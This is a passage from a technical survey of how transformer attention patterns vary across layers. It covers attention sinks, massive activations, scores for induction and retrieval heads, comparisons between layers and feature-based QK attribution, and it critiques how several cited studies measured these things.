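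Average row entropy fell from 0.7–0.75 in the first few layers to 0.3–0.4 in later ones. The printed formula doesn't divide by the maximum possible entropy, but the early values only make sense as "diffuse" if the researchers did divide by it. Without that division, a head that split its attention evenly between just two tokens would have an entropy of about 0.7, using natural logarithms.

If the account is right, a plot of the final layer shows a small and rather unusual part of the model. In a 32-layer model, the late phase covers about five layers and the middle phase about twenty. A final-layer plot in which each word attends to its neighbour would not show how attention behaves in those twenty layers. Entropy alone would not distinguish the two patterns, because attention to a single neighbour and attention to the first token both have low entropy.

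The two kinds of sharp attention also have different effects on the residual stream. In the middle layers, the first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to that token adds almost nothing. A late head that attends to its own position writes a full-sized value vector and can strengthen the information already in the residual stream at that position.

Attention patterns also depend on the prompt, more in some layers than in others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues searched 20,000 web texts for those that produced the strongest and the weakest sinks. In Pythia 410M, the two groups of texts had different sink scores in the middle and last layers but nearly the same entropy in the early layers. A deep head that attends to the first token on one prompt may do something useful on another, so one prompt is weaker evidence about a deep head than about an early layer's general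 spread of attention.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Attention sinks appear at the depth where a few components of the first token's vector in the residual stream suddenly grow to thousands of times the usual size. Researchers call these massive activations. In most of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, this happens between layers 0 and 5. Within each model, it happens at the same layer for any text.

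Their term "compression" refers to an effect of the same vector. They measured how evenly the vectors in a layer spread over different directions, and found that in the middle layers nearly all of their total squared length lies along one direction. This follows from geometry. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, at least M/(M + R) of the total lies along a single direction. In a text of 100 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99%.

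The bound holds whichever direction the other vectors point, so low entropy in this sense doesn't show that the vectors for the other words have lost any detail. "Compressed" is therefore a slightly misleading description of a layer in which one vector has grown very long.

Researchers used an ablation in LLaMA3-8B to test whether the massive activation causes the sinks. The feed-forward network in layer 0 produces the activation, so they removed that network's output at the first position and changed nothing else. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to 0 at every depth. The first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others instead of growing to at least 100 times their length.

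In two other models, Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B, the activation builds up in more than one stage, so the researchers had to remove contributions in several layers. They also mention exceptions in which the compression disappeared but the sinks remained. Across models, layer-to-layer growth in the first token's vector also correlated more strongly with the entropy of the layer's vectors (−0.9) than with the sink rate one layer later (0.58). Massive activations clearly cause sinks in LLaMA3-8B, but they probably don't fully explain sinks in every model.

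The LLaMA3-8B result also affects how to count evidence. If a single early feed-forward step produces the attention sinks in about thirty later layers, then observing sinks in all of those layers counts as one finding and is little evidence of whether the layers do similar work.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the cause further back, mainly in Llama-2-7B. The attention output at the first position is just its own value vector, while the output at later positions is an average of several. Averaging evens out differences, so the first position becomes an outlier. A neuron in an early feed-forward network responds strongly to this outlier and writes a very large number into a few components of the first token's vector. After rescaling, the largest component was about 263 times the average one. The first token therefore has nearly the same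 key in every text, and in many heads almost all the queries align with that key. In this model, attention to the first token jumps at around layer 2.

They then turned the token at position 10 into a sink by stopping it from attending to anything before it. Exaggerating how far its attention output differed from the average output also made it a sink, but lengthening the output vector by the same factor did not. Both successful interventions also worked in Llama-3-8B.

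A token can become a sink because of how attention built its vector, regardless of what the token means. At any depth where the sink is present, a plot showing heads attending strongly to the first word is poor evidence that the word influenced the answer.

Softmax forces attention heads to put their weight somewhere, which could be the only reason they attend to the first token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are a useful test case because each head has a learned extra option that absorbs weight without attending to any token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found first-token sinks in the middle layers of these models. They suggest that the extra option doesn't fully replace the sink because it has no value vector, so the model continues to use the massive activation as a kind of constant input.

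GPT-OSS causes two further problems for comparisons. The sink rate rises and falls between layers, probably because layers that can see the whole text alternate with layers that see only a limited window. Neighbouring layers can therefore look different for reasons unrelated to what they learned. The extra option also takes part of the weight, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1, and one has to rescale them before calculating entropy.

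### Sinks during training

The absence of sinks in early layers is one of the more consistent findings. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked sinks during the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. The paper reports ten checkpoints per model, but in one passage gives eight for OLMoE.

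Xu classified attention heads using artificial texts of 256 random tokens, in which one token appears early and again at the end. At the second appearance, Xu calculated the ratio of each head's weight on each of several target positions to its weight on other positions. The targets included the first token, the preceding token and the current token. Xu assigned each head to the class with the highest ratio, if that ratio was above 30.

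This rule is quite different from a sink score of 0.3. If the comparison is with the average weight on all other positions, a first-token weight of a little over 0.1 is enough to pass. But each head gets only one label, so a head with 0.3 of its weight on the first token and 0.5 on the preceding one counts as a preceding-token head. A layer with no sink heads by Xu's rule may therefore still send a fair amount of attention to the first token.

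Layers 0 and 1 had no sink heads at any checkpoint in any of the three models. At the end of training, the counts for the two models without experts were:

| Layers | Pythia 1B, sink heads out of 8 per layer | OLMo 1B, sink heads out of 16 per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2–3 | 0, 0 | 14, 16 |
| 4–8 | 8, 7, 7, 6, 7 | 16, 15, 16, 16, 15 |
| 9–12 | 7, 7, 7, 5 | 16, 16, 15, 15 |
| 13–15 | 4, 4, 5 | 16, 14, 7 |

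These counts fit the three phases fairly well, even though Xu used a different rule and random text. The sink pattern eases at the end of the stack but does not disappear, since 5 of Pythia's 8 heads and 7 of OLMo's 16 still count as sinks in the last layer. Averaging the final layer's heads therefore mixes these heads with others that attend to something more informative.

Xu reports that sinks first appear in the middle layers and spread outward. Results from Pythia and OLMoE support this. Pythia's first sinks appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14. OLMoE's appeared in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13, and layer 2 followed only about halfway through training. The direction of spread is hard to establish in OLMo because it happened between two checkpoints. After 117 billion training tokens, all 19 of its sink heads were in layers 3 to 5, near the bottom of the 16-layer model. By the next checkpoint,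 at 264 billion tokens, 70% of all its heads were sinks.

In OLMo and OLMoE, half of the heads had become attention sinks only after 10 to 20 times as much training as the first induction heads took to form. Comparing layers at an early checkpoint would therefore miss the pattern that later dominates most of them.

Xu argues that the architecture causes the absence of sinks in layers 0 and 1. The mechanism Li and colleagues describe makes this plausible, because a massive activation must go through an attention step and a feed-forward step to form before any head can attend to it. But this guarantees only that layer 0 has no sinks. In LLaMA3-8B, the feed-forward network in layer 0 already produces the activation, so sinks could form in layer 1.

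The sample is also small. Xu, working alone, studied one training run of each model, and no model had more than about a billion active parameters. The paper is inconsistent about when OLMo's first sink appears. The text puts it at 10 billion training tokens, but a table shows no sink up to 52 billion.

Accounts differ somewhat on what early heads do instead. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe diffuse attention, while Xu quotes an earlier study of Llama-2-7B, which found that the first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens. Both can be right, because a head can spread its attention evenly over nearby tokens. If it divides its weight equally among the last ten tokens, it has a high entropy of 3.3 bits, which would suggest broad mixing, but a mean distance of only 4.5 tokens, which would suggest a local pattern. Reporting both measures would settle the question for a given model.

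### Do the middle layers mix information or not?

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rather different picture of the middle layers. The researchers used AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method described earlier, to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. For 23 such failures in Qwen3-0.6B, they divided the relevance at the final position in each layer among three sources: the first token, all other tokens, and a remainder that they assign to the position itself.

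They found that the contribution of other tokens peaks in the middle layers, and that the first token contributes more in later layers than in early ones. In the three-phase account, mixing between tokens largely stops in the middle layers, and attention sinks weaken towards the final layers. The two studies appear to contradict each other on both points.

The figures resolve part of the conflict. Tan and colleagues calculate the share of other tokens as a fraction of the total for those tokens and the position itself, so the two shares add up to 1. The position's own share was 0.73 in early layers and between 0.49 and 0.51 in the middle and late ones. The share of other tokens therefore rose from about 0.27 to 0.51 in the middle, then fell by perhaps two percentage points. With 23 cases, the rise after the early layers is believable, but the later fall is too small to be good evidence of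 a peak in the middle.

The two studies also measure different things. Attention weights include the large share that goes to the first token, while relevance depends on what reaches the answer. Suppose a middle-layer head puts 0.9 of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.05, and the remaining 0.1 on other tokens whose value vectors have length 1. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.045 for the first token and 0.1 for the others. The other tokens then supply about 69% of what the head moves, though they receive only 10% of its attention. An attention plot would show almost no mixing between tokens in a layer like this, even though the layer does a good deal of it.

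Pruning may have distorted the results for early layers in the opposite direction. Tan and colleagues dropped weak links between positions to keep their graphs manageable, and they attributed whatever the remaining links didn't explain to the position itself. Diffuse attention consists of many weak links, so if early heads mix broadly, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report, Tan and colleagues would have counted some of that mixing as the position's own contribution.

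The increase in the first token's contribution is harder to explain. Relative to the other two sources combined, it rose from about 0.15 in early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 in later ones. The choice of boundaries accounts for some of this increase. Tan and colleagues treat layers 19 to 27 as late, but in a 28-layer model the last 15% begins at about layer 24, so five of their nine late layers (19 to 23) belong to the earlier phase in which sinks are supposed to be strong. Their individual graphs also show the largest changes in the first token's contribution at around layers 24 to 26, close to the boundary in the three-phase account, though this doesn't show that both studies found the same change.

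The inputs were also unusual, because every case was a failure that a simpler map of the input tokens had not explained. Perhaps first-token influence grows in late layers specifically when a model is about to make a mistake. This growth may also be a tendency of small models, since in one maths example the first token's contribution fell from 0.145 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.041 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Tan and colleagues also examined only the position that produces the next token, while sink scores average over all positions.

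Attention patterns across layers can also differ between models. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that the first-token sink in DeepSeek-14B is weakest in the middle layers, where it should be strong under the three-phase account. Other tokens become sinks at that depth. In one set of examples, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 were ordinary up to layer 22, then their vectors lined up with the first token's and grew very long. These secondary sinks are usually uninformative tokens and last 2 to 22 layers.

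Several generations of Qwen models have secondary sinks, but CodeLlama and some other families don't. The sinks are weak or absent in small base models, so they probably don't explain the results for Qwen3-0.6B.

The two studies are again hard to compare directly because they measured sinks differently. Wong and colleagues averaged sink scores over all the heads in a layer, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted the heads that scored above 0.3. If the average score dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 in the middle layers and then recovered, the sink rate could still stay near 1 throughout. Input length could also matter, because Wong and colleagues used long reasoning texts, whereas the maths problems in the other study stopped at 1,024 tokens, before the first of the three secondary sinks in the example.

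A sink rate computed only for the first token would miss secondary sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use a measure that doesn't assume where the sink is. They add up the attention each position receives, treat the totals as shares, and calculate how concentrated those shares are. In Pythia 410M, this revealed a head with a sink at a token other than the first.

The difference between attention weights and relevance is probably enough to explain how the middle layers can have strong sinks and still pass on context. It is still unclear whether the first token matters more or less near the final layer. A fair test would calculate sink scores, value-weighted attention and relevance for the same model and prompts, including some that the model answers correctly.

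### How similar are the patterns in different layers?

The measures so far describe one layer at a time. To compare two layers directly, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For attention patterns p and q with average m, it is

½ Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention patterns is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they have no position in common. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.69, so values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same base.

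*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that findings at one layer hold at another. They ran 100 examples from each of two datasets through four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, averaged the attention heads within each layer, and compared every pair of layers. Most divergences were around 0.05 or lower, and neighbouring layers were especially similar. The same layers resembled each other on both datasets. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, the fifth and sixth layers were always similar, and the first always differed from the rest.

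Averaging attention across a layer's heads can make layers look more alike than they are. Suppose one layer has two heads, one that attends only to "cat" and one that attends only to "sat", while both heads in a second layer split their attention equally between the two words. The layers have identical averages, although no head in one matches any head in the other.

Mu and colleagues also compared individual heads. When they matched heads by their number within the layer, the divergence rose to about 0.2, no better than random matching. This is as expected, since the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. Finding a behaviour in head 5 of layer 20 is therefore no reason to look for it in head 5 of layer 21. When they instead matched each head with its most similar counterpart, the divergence fell below 0.1 in most layers. Because this method picks the best match for every head, it shows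 the most similarity one could find.

The queries, keys and values of neighbouring layers were less similar than their attention weights, and similarity dropped again once the weights were multiplied by the values. So although neighbouring layers have similar attention patterns, their heads may produce different outputs.

Mu and colleagues then used this similarity to build LISA, a system in which a layer borrows the attention scores of the layer below instead of calculating its own in full. A small network rearranges the heads, and a second component estimates the remaining difference. With LISA in 53–84% of their layers, the models performed about as well as before on 13 benchmarks, and LLaMA3-8B ran up to 19.5% faster. One layer's attention pattern is evidently a good basis for predicting the next layer's. But the adjustments were necessary, because copying attention weights unchanged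 in shallow layers could make performance collapse.

Shared sinks could account for a large part of this similarity. Consider an invented example with three tokens, in which two layers both give the first token 0.90 of their weight:

| | Layer A | Layer B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tokens | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.053 bits |
| First token dropped, the rest rescaled | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.53 bits |

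The two layers rank the second and third tokens in opposite order, but with the first token included, their divergence is close to the 0.05 that Mu and colleagues describe as high similarity. If both layers give the first token the same weight s, the full divergence is exactly 1 − s times the divergence computed on the remaining tokens alone, which explains the tenfold difference. When both layers put 95% of their weight on the first token, they can't differ by more than 0.05 bits, even if their attention to the other tokens doesn't overlap at all.

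Mu and colleagues studied the kind of models that have strong sinks, and their description of the comparison doesn't mention removing the first token. If the similarity came largely from sinks, we would also expect the first layer of LLaMA3-8B to be an outlier, as it is, because the massive activation in that model forms only at the end of that layer. A divergence of 0.05 therefore can't establish that attention outside the sinks is the same across layers, though none of this proves that it differs.

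They also found more similarity on the easier of their two datasets and concluded that easy inputs make attention more redundant. The easier dataset had much shorter inputs, so length could partly explain the difference.

Dropping the sink and rescaling also has a drawback. If the first token gets 0.99 of the weight, the remaining 0.01 determines the whole comparison. If two other tokens get weights of 0.008 and 0.002 in one layer and the reverse in the other, the layers diverge by only 0.003 bits with the sink included, but by 0.28 bits without it. That difference is noise if the remaining tokens have small value vectors, but if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the last 1% of the weight could supply most of the head's output.

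Comparing norm-based weights instead of raw ones handles both cases, because a sink with a very short value vector then contributes little to the comparison. The secondary sinks in DeepSeek-14B also have short value vectors, so the same calculation reduces their influence even if no one has identified them.

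## Scoring heads for known functions at each depth

Entropy, mean distance and sink scores describe the shape of an attention pattern but not what the head does. To find out whether a particular function occurs at other depths, researchers choose a behaviour in advance and measure how strongly every head shows it. This gives one score per head, and the scores can be charted for the whole model with the final layer as one row.

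### Building a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that predicts where a head should attend, such as attending to the preceding token.
2. Build inputs in which that target position is unambiguous.
3. Average each head's attention weight on the target over many positions and inputs.
4. Plot the scores in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head.

Almost any text will do for previous-token heads. An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so the input has to repeat itself. Take the six tokens "lamp river seven lamp river seven". At the second "lamp", in position 4, the target is the "river" in position 2. At the second "river" it is the "seven" in position 3, and at the second "seven" it is the "lamp" in position 4. The induction score is the average weight on these three targets. Here are four invented heads:

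| What the head does | Position 4 on 2 | Position 5 on 3 | Position 6 on 4 | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the earlier match and attends to the next token | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attends to the earlier copy of the same token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Spreads its attention evenly | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Always attends two tokens back | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

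The last head gets the highest score without matching anything, because the sequence repeats every three tokens and every target therefore lies two positions back. If the repeated part has 50 tokens, the targets lie 49 positions back, where few heads would attend by default, and varying the length would reveal any that did. Longer sequences also lower the score a head can get by chance. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 on the second half of a 50-token sequence shown twice.

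*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a typical set-up. The researchers drew 50 random tokens, excluding the most common and the rarest, and averaged the scores over five sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads (roughly 30) scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. These heads were spread over various layers, so the model has no single "induction layer". Many of them probably share their layers with sink heads.

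The choice of tokens also limits what a score can show. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports separate scores for text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of both, because the model it studies, SpiritLM, processes all three. Scores on exact repeats can't show whether a head matches words by meaning or sound.

### Attending to a token and copying it

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) requires an induction head both to attend to the right token on repeated random sequences and to raise the probability of that token coming next. The induction score measures only the attention.

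*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) adds a copying score computed from the head's weights. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's OV circuit and the output matrix gives a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. Positive eigenvalues of this table mean that attending to tokens tends to raise their own scores. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, so a perfect copier scores 1, and a head with eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 would score 0.6.

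The copying score is calculated as if the head read plain token embeddings and wrote directly to the output. Both assumptions are doubtful for a head in the middle of the model.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* uses only the attention score, on the grounds that many less relevant heads also copy, while a high attention score is specific to induction heads. This is a sensible way to pick candidates, but a head that scores 0.98 may still have little effect on the answer, and only an intervention on the head can show whether it does.

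### What remains of the 2019 findings

Researchers began linking heads to functions before today's large decoders existed. Clark and colleagues (2019) identified the well-known heads for grammatical relations in BERT. In the same year, Vig and Belinkov reported that different heads in GPT-2 perform different functions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave the BERT studies out of their survey of decoder models, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, and call many conclusions of that period outdated.

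That judgement seems too harsh on the functions themselves. The survey lists heads that pick out subjects and objects. Ferrando and Voita also looked in Llama 2-7B for two kinds of head that other researchers had described in translation encoders in 2019, and found both. Previous-token heads were nearly always by far the most important heads in their layers. Subword-merging heads, which carry information from the earlier pieces of a split word to the later ones, appeared in the lower layers.

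Subword-merging heads mattered almost only when the current token was a later piece of a word, so testing the model only on short, common words would miss them. Their position in the early layers fits the earlier evidence that the vector at a word's last piece starts to resemble the whole word at about layer 8.

The method of measurement did change. The older studies classified heads by their attention weights, whereas Ferrando and Voita used each token's contribution to the head's output. They counted a head as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence came from the preceding token in at least 70% of cases. Under this rule, a head that looks like a sink from its attention weights can still count as a previous-token head, which matters most in the middle layers.

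Head functions are a much better guide than layer numbers from 2019, because previous-token heads occur at different depths even in different sizes of Pythia.

### Heads that attend the same way in every text

Researchers can also look for heads that depend on position without specifying a target, by measuring how much each head's attention pattern changes from one text to another. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did this in a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. For each head, they averaged the squared difference between its pattern on each text and its mean pattern, then picked the 36 of 144 heads that varied least.

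Most of these heads were in the earlier layers. In three training runs, 30 or 31 of the 36 heads that met the criterion a quarter of the way through training still met it at the halfway point. The researchers then replaced the attention patterns of the 36 heads with fixed averages and continued training. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was only 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention. The heads' output still depended on the text because the values they collected did.

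This measure favours heads that spread their attention widely. With layers matched, the selected heads had a normalised entropy of 0.84 and placed 19% of their attention on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 0.68 and 41% for the others. A sharp previous-token head that occasionally attends elsewhere may vary more than a diffuse head that reacts slightly to everything. The result supports the view that early attention is diffuse, but it is not a count of positional heads by layer.

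### Retrieval heads and function-vector heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts out of long documents. They hid a short answer, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked a question about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes their scoring rule. A head retrieves a token if the model is generating that token and the head's strongest attention is on the same token in the text. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it retrieves, averaged over tests. If it retrieves three tokens of a five-token needle, it scores 0.6 on that test.

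The rule is stricter than averaging attention weights because it requires the attended token to appear in the answer, but it doesn't show that the head caused the token to appear. It can also miss heads at depths with strong attention sinks. For example, a head that puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token and 0.4 on the correct needle token gets no credit, although the needle token may supply nearly all of the head's output.

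Wu and colleagues found that models derived from one base model use the same retrieval heads, whether the base model was trained further on long texts, tuned for chat or converted into a model with several expert networks. A map of the base model's retrieval heads is therefore a reasonable starting point for its chat version.

Function-vector heads are harder to find by attention because the task they represent has no single target position, so researchers identify them by their effect on the answer. Given the examples "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for instance, a model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. The outputs of function-vector heads add up to a vector that represents the task and can make the model perform it. Zheng and colleagues place these heads in the middle layers.

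In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt conclude that induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct but correlated. A head with a high induction score can therefore matter for a different reason. Their models ranged from a 6-layer Pythia to one with 32 layers. Relative depth is more useful than layer number for comparing such models, because the middle is layer 3 in the shallowest and layer 16 in the deepest.

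### Rough bands of depth

Zheng and colleagues divide a model's layers into shallow, middle and deep thirds, which in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small are layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. Some of the less familiar heads in their catalogue are:

| Head | Function | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Brings in facts stored in the model's weights | Shallow or middle |
| Constant | Attends evenly to all options of a multiple-choice question | Middle |
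| Single-letter | Attends mainly to one option | Middle |
| Coherence | Helps keep the output fluent and in the right language | Middle or deep |
| Mixed | Combines the results of earlier heads | Deep |
| Amplification | Strengthens the signal for the correct option | Deep |

For a multiple-choice question, a late attention map may therefore highlight the letter of the chosen option, even if the model compared the options in earlier layers. The bands describe most cases, but Zheng and colleagues note that on multiple-choice questions and on a task about who received a gift, models go back to reading the context in deeper layers. The entries come from studies that used different models and tests, so the table doesn't describe any one model.

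Most known heads in the survey process information in the prompt, which is also what most researchers have looked for. Fewer have a known role in recalling facts or preparing the output. A layer may lack named heads only because nobody has tested it for the right behaviour.

Ferrando and Voita found several heads that a search based on English prose would have missed. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition in Llama 2-7B were among the least important on ordinary web text. Other heads specialised in code, in layers 17 and 19, or in languages other than English, in layers 13 and 23. The code heads raised the scores of tokens such as "Xcode" and "iPhone", and the non-English heads promoted words from several languages.

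### Finding the relevant part of the context

Many pictures of final-layer attention are meant to show which part of the prompt the model used. Several studies suggest that attention settles on the relevant part in the middle layers and above.

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, a list of 50 random key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt to each pair, and repeated the test with the requested pair in different positions. Attention followed the requested pair only from layer 14 onwards. Lower layers attended to the beginning or end of the list wherever the pair was. The researchers treat layers 15 to 20, roughly the middle fifth of the model, as the ones related to retrieval.

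Even in those layers, the right pair received less attention in the middle of the list than at either end. A score based on one fixed target position could therefore be too high or too low, so it is better to vary the position. The lower layers also influenced the result, although their own attention maps showed no retrieval. Blocking the right pair's tokens from attending to earlier pairs in only the layers below 9 increased attention to the right pair in layers 15 to 20.

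Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, used questions about long documents with the evidence sentences already marked, and found that certain middle-layer heads consistently attended more to the evidence. They built a filter from part of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to remove irrelevant documents before the model answers. The filter combines the first 13 of the model's 32 layers with an attention layer initialized from 16 heads in layer 14. It does not use the other 18 layers.

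The heads needed further training before the filter worked well. Without it, they gave a lot of attention to irrelevant text, and even when every document was irrelevant, some documents consistently received high attention. A strong attention weight may therefore mean only that a passage was the least irrelevant one, so inputs without any correct target are a useful control. The trained filter made the documents about 17 times shorter and improved answer accuracy by 1.9 points compared with using all the documents.

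Luo and colleagues also found that attention to the first token grew as the documents became less relevant. A high sink weight can therefore indicate that the head has nothing to retrieve, even if the first token contributes no content.

### Sub-questions in different layers

A question may depend on several passages, and attention to them may peak at different depths. *AttentionRetriever* (Fu, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Chicago's population at the time of the Great Fire. One passage dates the fire to 1871, and the reader needs that date to recognise the passage with the right population figure.

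They tested Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B and Mistral 7B on questions that break down into such steps. In each layer, they averaged the attention from question to document over all heads and scored each paragraph by its highest weight. They recorded the rank of the correct paragraph for each sub-question.

Only certain layers ranked the correct paragraphs well, mostly in the second half of the model. Earlier layers tended to rank the paragraph for the independent first sub-question higher, while later layers ranked the paragraphs for dependent sub-questions higher. This pattern held broadly in all three models, but it comes from smooth curves fitted to average ranks, so it shows a tendency rather than the exact layer where one step ends and the next begins.

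Fu and colleagues suggest that background passages get little attention in the best-ranking layers because earlier layers have already moved the passages' content elsewhere. If so, an attention map from a late layer would highlight the population figure for the Chicago question and leave out the passage with the date, although the model had used both. This is the token-mixing problem at the level of passages rather than words.

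However, Ye, Wang and Wang reported in 2025 that the final layer of Qwen-2 identifies relevant text accurately without training. Fu and colleagues consider those experiments very limited and warn that the finding may not extend to other layers or models. The two results are compatible, because the final layer can do well in one model even if another layer does better.

Fu and colleagues' retrieval system uses only the layers that ranked the correct paragraph best for at least one sub-question. The Llama version reached an average F1 score of 0.528 on six single-document datasets when it scored sentences by attention alone, and 0.448 when it used conventional text embeddings instead. F1 combines the share of retrieved passages that are correct with the share of correct passages retrieved. The selected layers evidently contain useful information, but the tests don't include a version that uses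 only the final layer, so they don't measure how much worse it would do.

In Llama-3.2 3B, tested on needles hidden in documents of about 100,000 tokens, the number of heads whose strongest attention was on the needle did not fall when the needle was in the middle. This seems to contradict the Mistral-7B result, but the number of heads can stay the same while their average weight on the needle clearly declines. A head's weight on the needle can drop from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, and still be its largest.

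The way of combining weights over a passage matters as well. Suppose passage A has 100 tokens with a weight of 0.002 each, while passage B has 20 tokens, one with a weight of 0.06 and the rest with 0.001:

| Method | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, as in *AttnComp* | 0.200 | 0.079 |
| Average, as in the Mistral-7B test | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Maximum, as in *AttentionRetriever* | 0.002 | 0.060 |

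The sum gives the longer passage a higher score, while the other two rank the passage with a single strong match first. Two studies could therefore identify different layers as best from the same attention weights.

### When a layer average hides the function

In layer 15 of Mistral-7B, only some of the 32 heads followed the right pair. Averaging over a layer's heads can hide them. If 4 heads put 0.5 of their attention on the pair and the other 28 put 0.01 on it, the average is 0.071.

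This also weakens the claim that retrieval starts at layer 14, because that claim is based on layer averages. If one head in layer 10 put 0.5 of its attention on the right pair and the other 31 put 0.01 on it, the average would be only 0.025, which is easy to overlook in a heatmap. The averages show that most heads below layer 14 don't retrieve the pair, but they don't rule out that a few do. *AttentionRetriever* averages the heads in each layer before ranking the paragraphs, so its results for early layers have the same limitation.

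Plotting every head's score avoids this, as does reporting a layer's highest score next to its average. The highest of 32 scores will be somewhat inflated by chance, so checking the top-scoring heads on new inputs helps.

### How heads become different during training

Heads in a trained model differ within and between layers, but the layers may start out much alike. For a simplified model with small starting weights and no feed-forward networks, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* that all layers learn approximately the same associations in the earliest steps of training. A token comes to attend to tokens that help predict what follows it, based on how often words follow one another or occur in the same context.

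They compared this prediction with Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model, at different points in training. They fed the model one token at a time and recorded the vector that reached each layer. They used these vectors and a head's QK circuit to calculate how strongly each token would attend to every other, then measured how closely the result resembled the theoretical associations.

Individual heads in layer 2 learned the predicted associations slowly and matched them well only at later steps. Heads in layer 13 diverged from one another faster than those in layers 2 and 24. Im and colleagues take this as a sign that specialisation starts in the intermediate layers.

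The layer averages showed a different pattern. Early in training, all layers except the first matched the theory closely, and the earlier layers were the first to drift away from it. Both results can be true, because a layer's average can change while its heads remain similar if they all move away from the predicted associations together, whereas heads that move in different directions become specialised.

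The comparison covers three layers of one model, so it can't show exactly where specialisation begins. "Specialised" here means only that the heads differ in how well they match the theory, not that their functions are known. Because the inputs are single tokens, the comparison can't detect some interesting functions, such as induction. Every token is also in the first position, where many models produce massive activations. These could make the vectors for different tokens look unusually similar in the middle layers, so the differences among the heads in layer 13 might not be the same on ordinary text.

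## Explaining heads whose attention patterns are hard to read

Scoring a head requires a guess about where it should attend, and for many heads nobody has a good guess because their patterns connect words with no obvious relation or mix several kinds of behaviour. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and found only 14 that might have a single role. They estimate that about 90% do at least two things.

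When a head's attention pattern is hard to read, it can help to look at what the vectors contain instead of which tokens they belong to. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a learned feature, and its activation is the amount of it in a given vector. Researchers label a feature by judging what the texts where it is most active have in common, so the labels can be wrong. For example, "a Zambian feature" means a direction that is active mainly on text about Zambia.

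### Writing an attention score as a sum of feature pairs

If both vectors in the attention score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d are sums of features, one can multiply out the product. Let fₚ(i) be the activation of feature p at position i, and vₚ its direction. Then

score = Σₚ Σ_q fₚ(i) f_q(j) · (vₚᵀ W_QK v_q / √d) + remaining terms

The remaining terms contain biases and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, so researchers can compute it without running the model on any text and see which pairs of features could attract attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call this breakdown QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

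One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Here is an invented calculation for a head that attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", with two features at each position and no remaining terms:

| Feature at "Aunt" (activation) | Feature at "Sally" (activation) | Pair weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is "Aunt" (2) | Follows "Aunt" (3) | 0.8 | 4.8 |
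| Current token is "Aunt" (2) | First name (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
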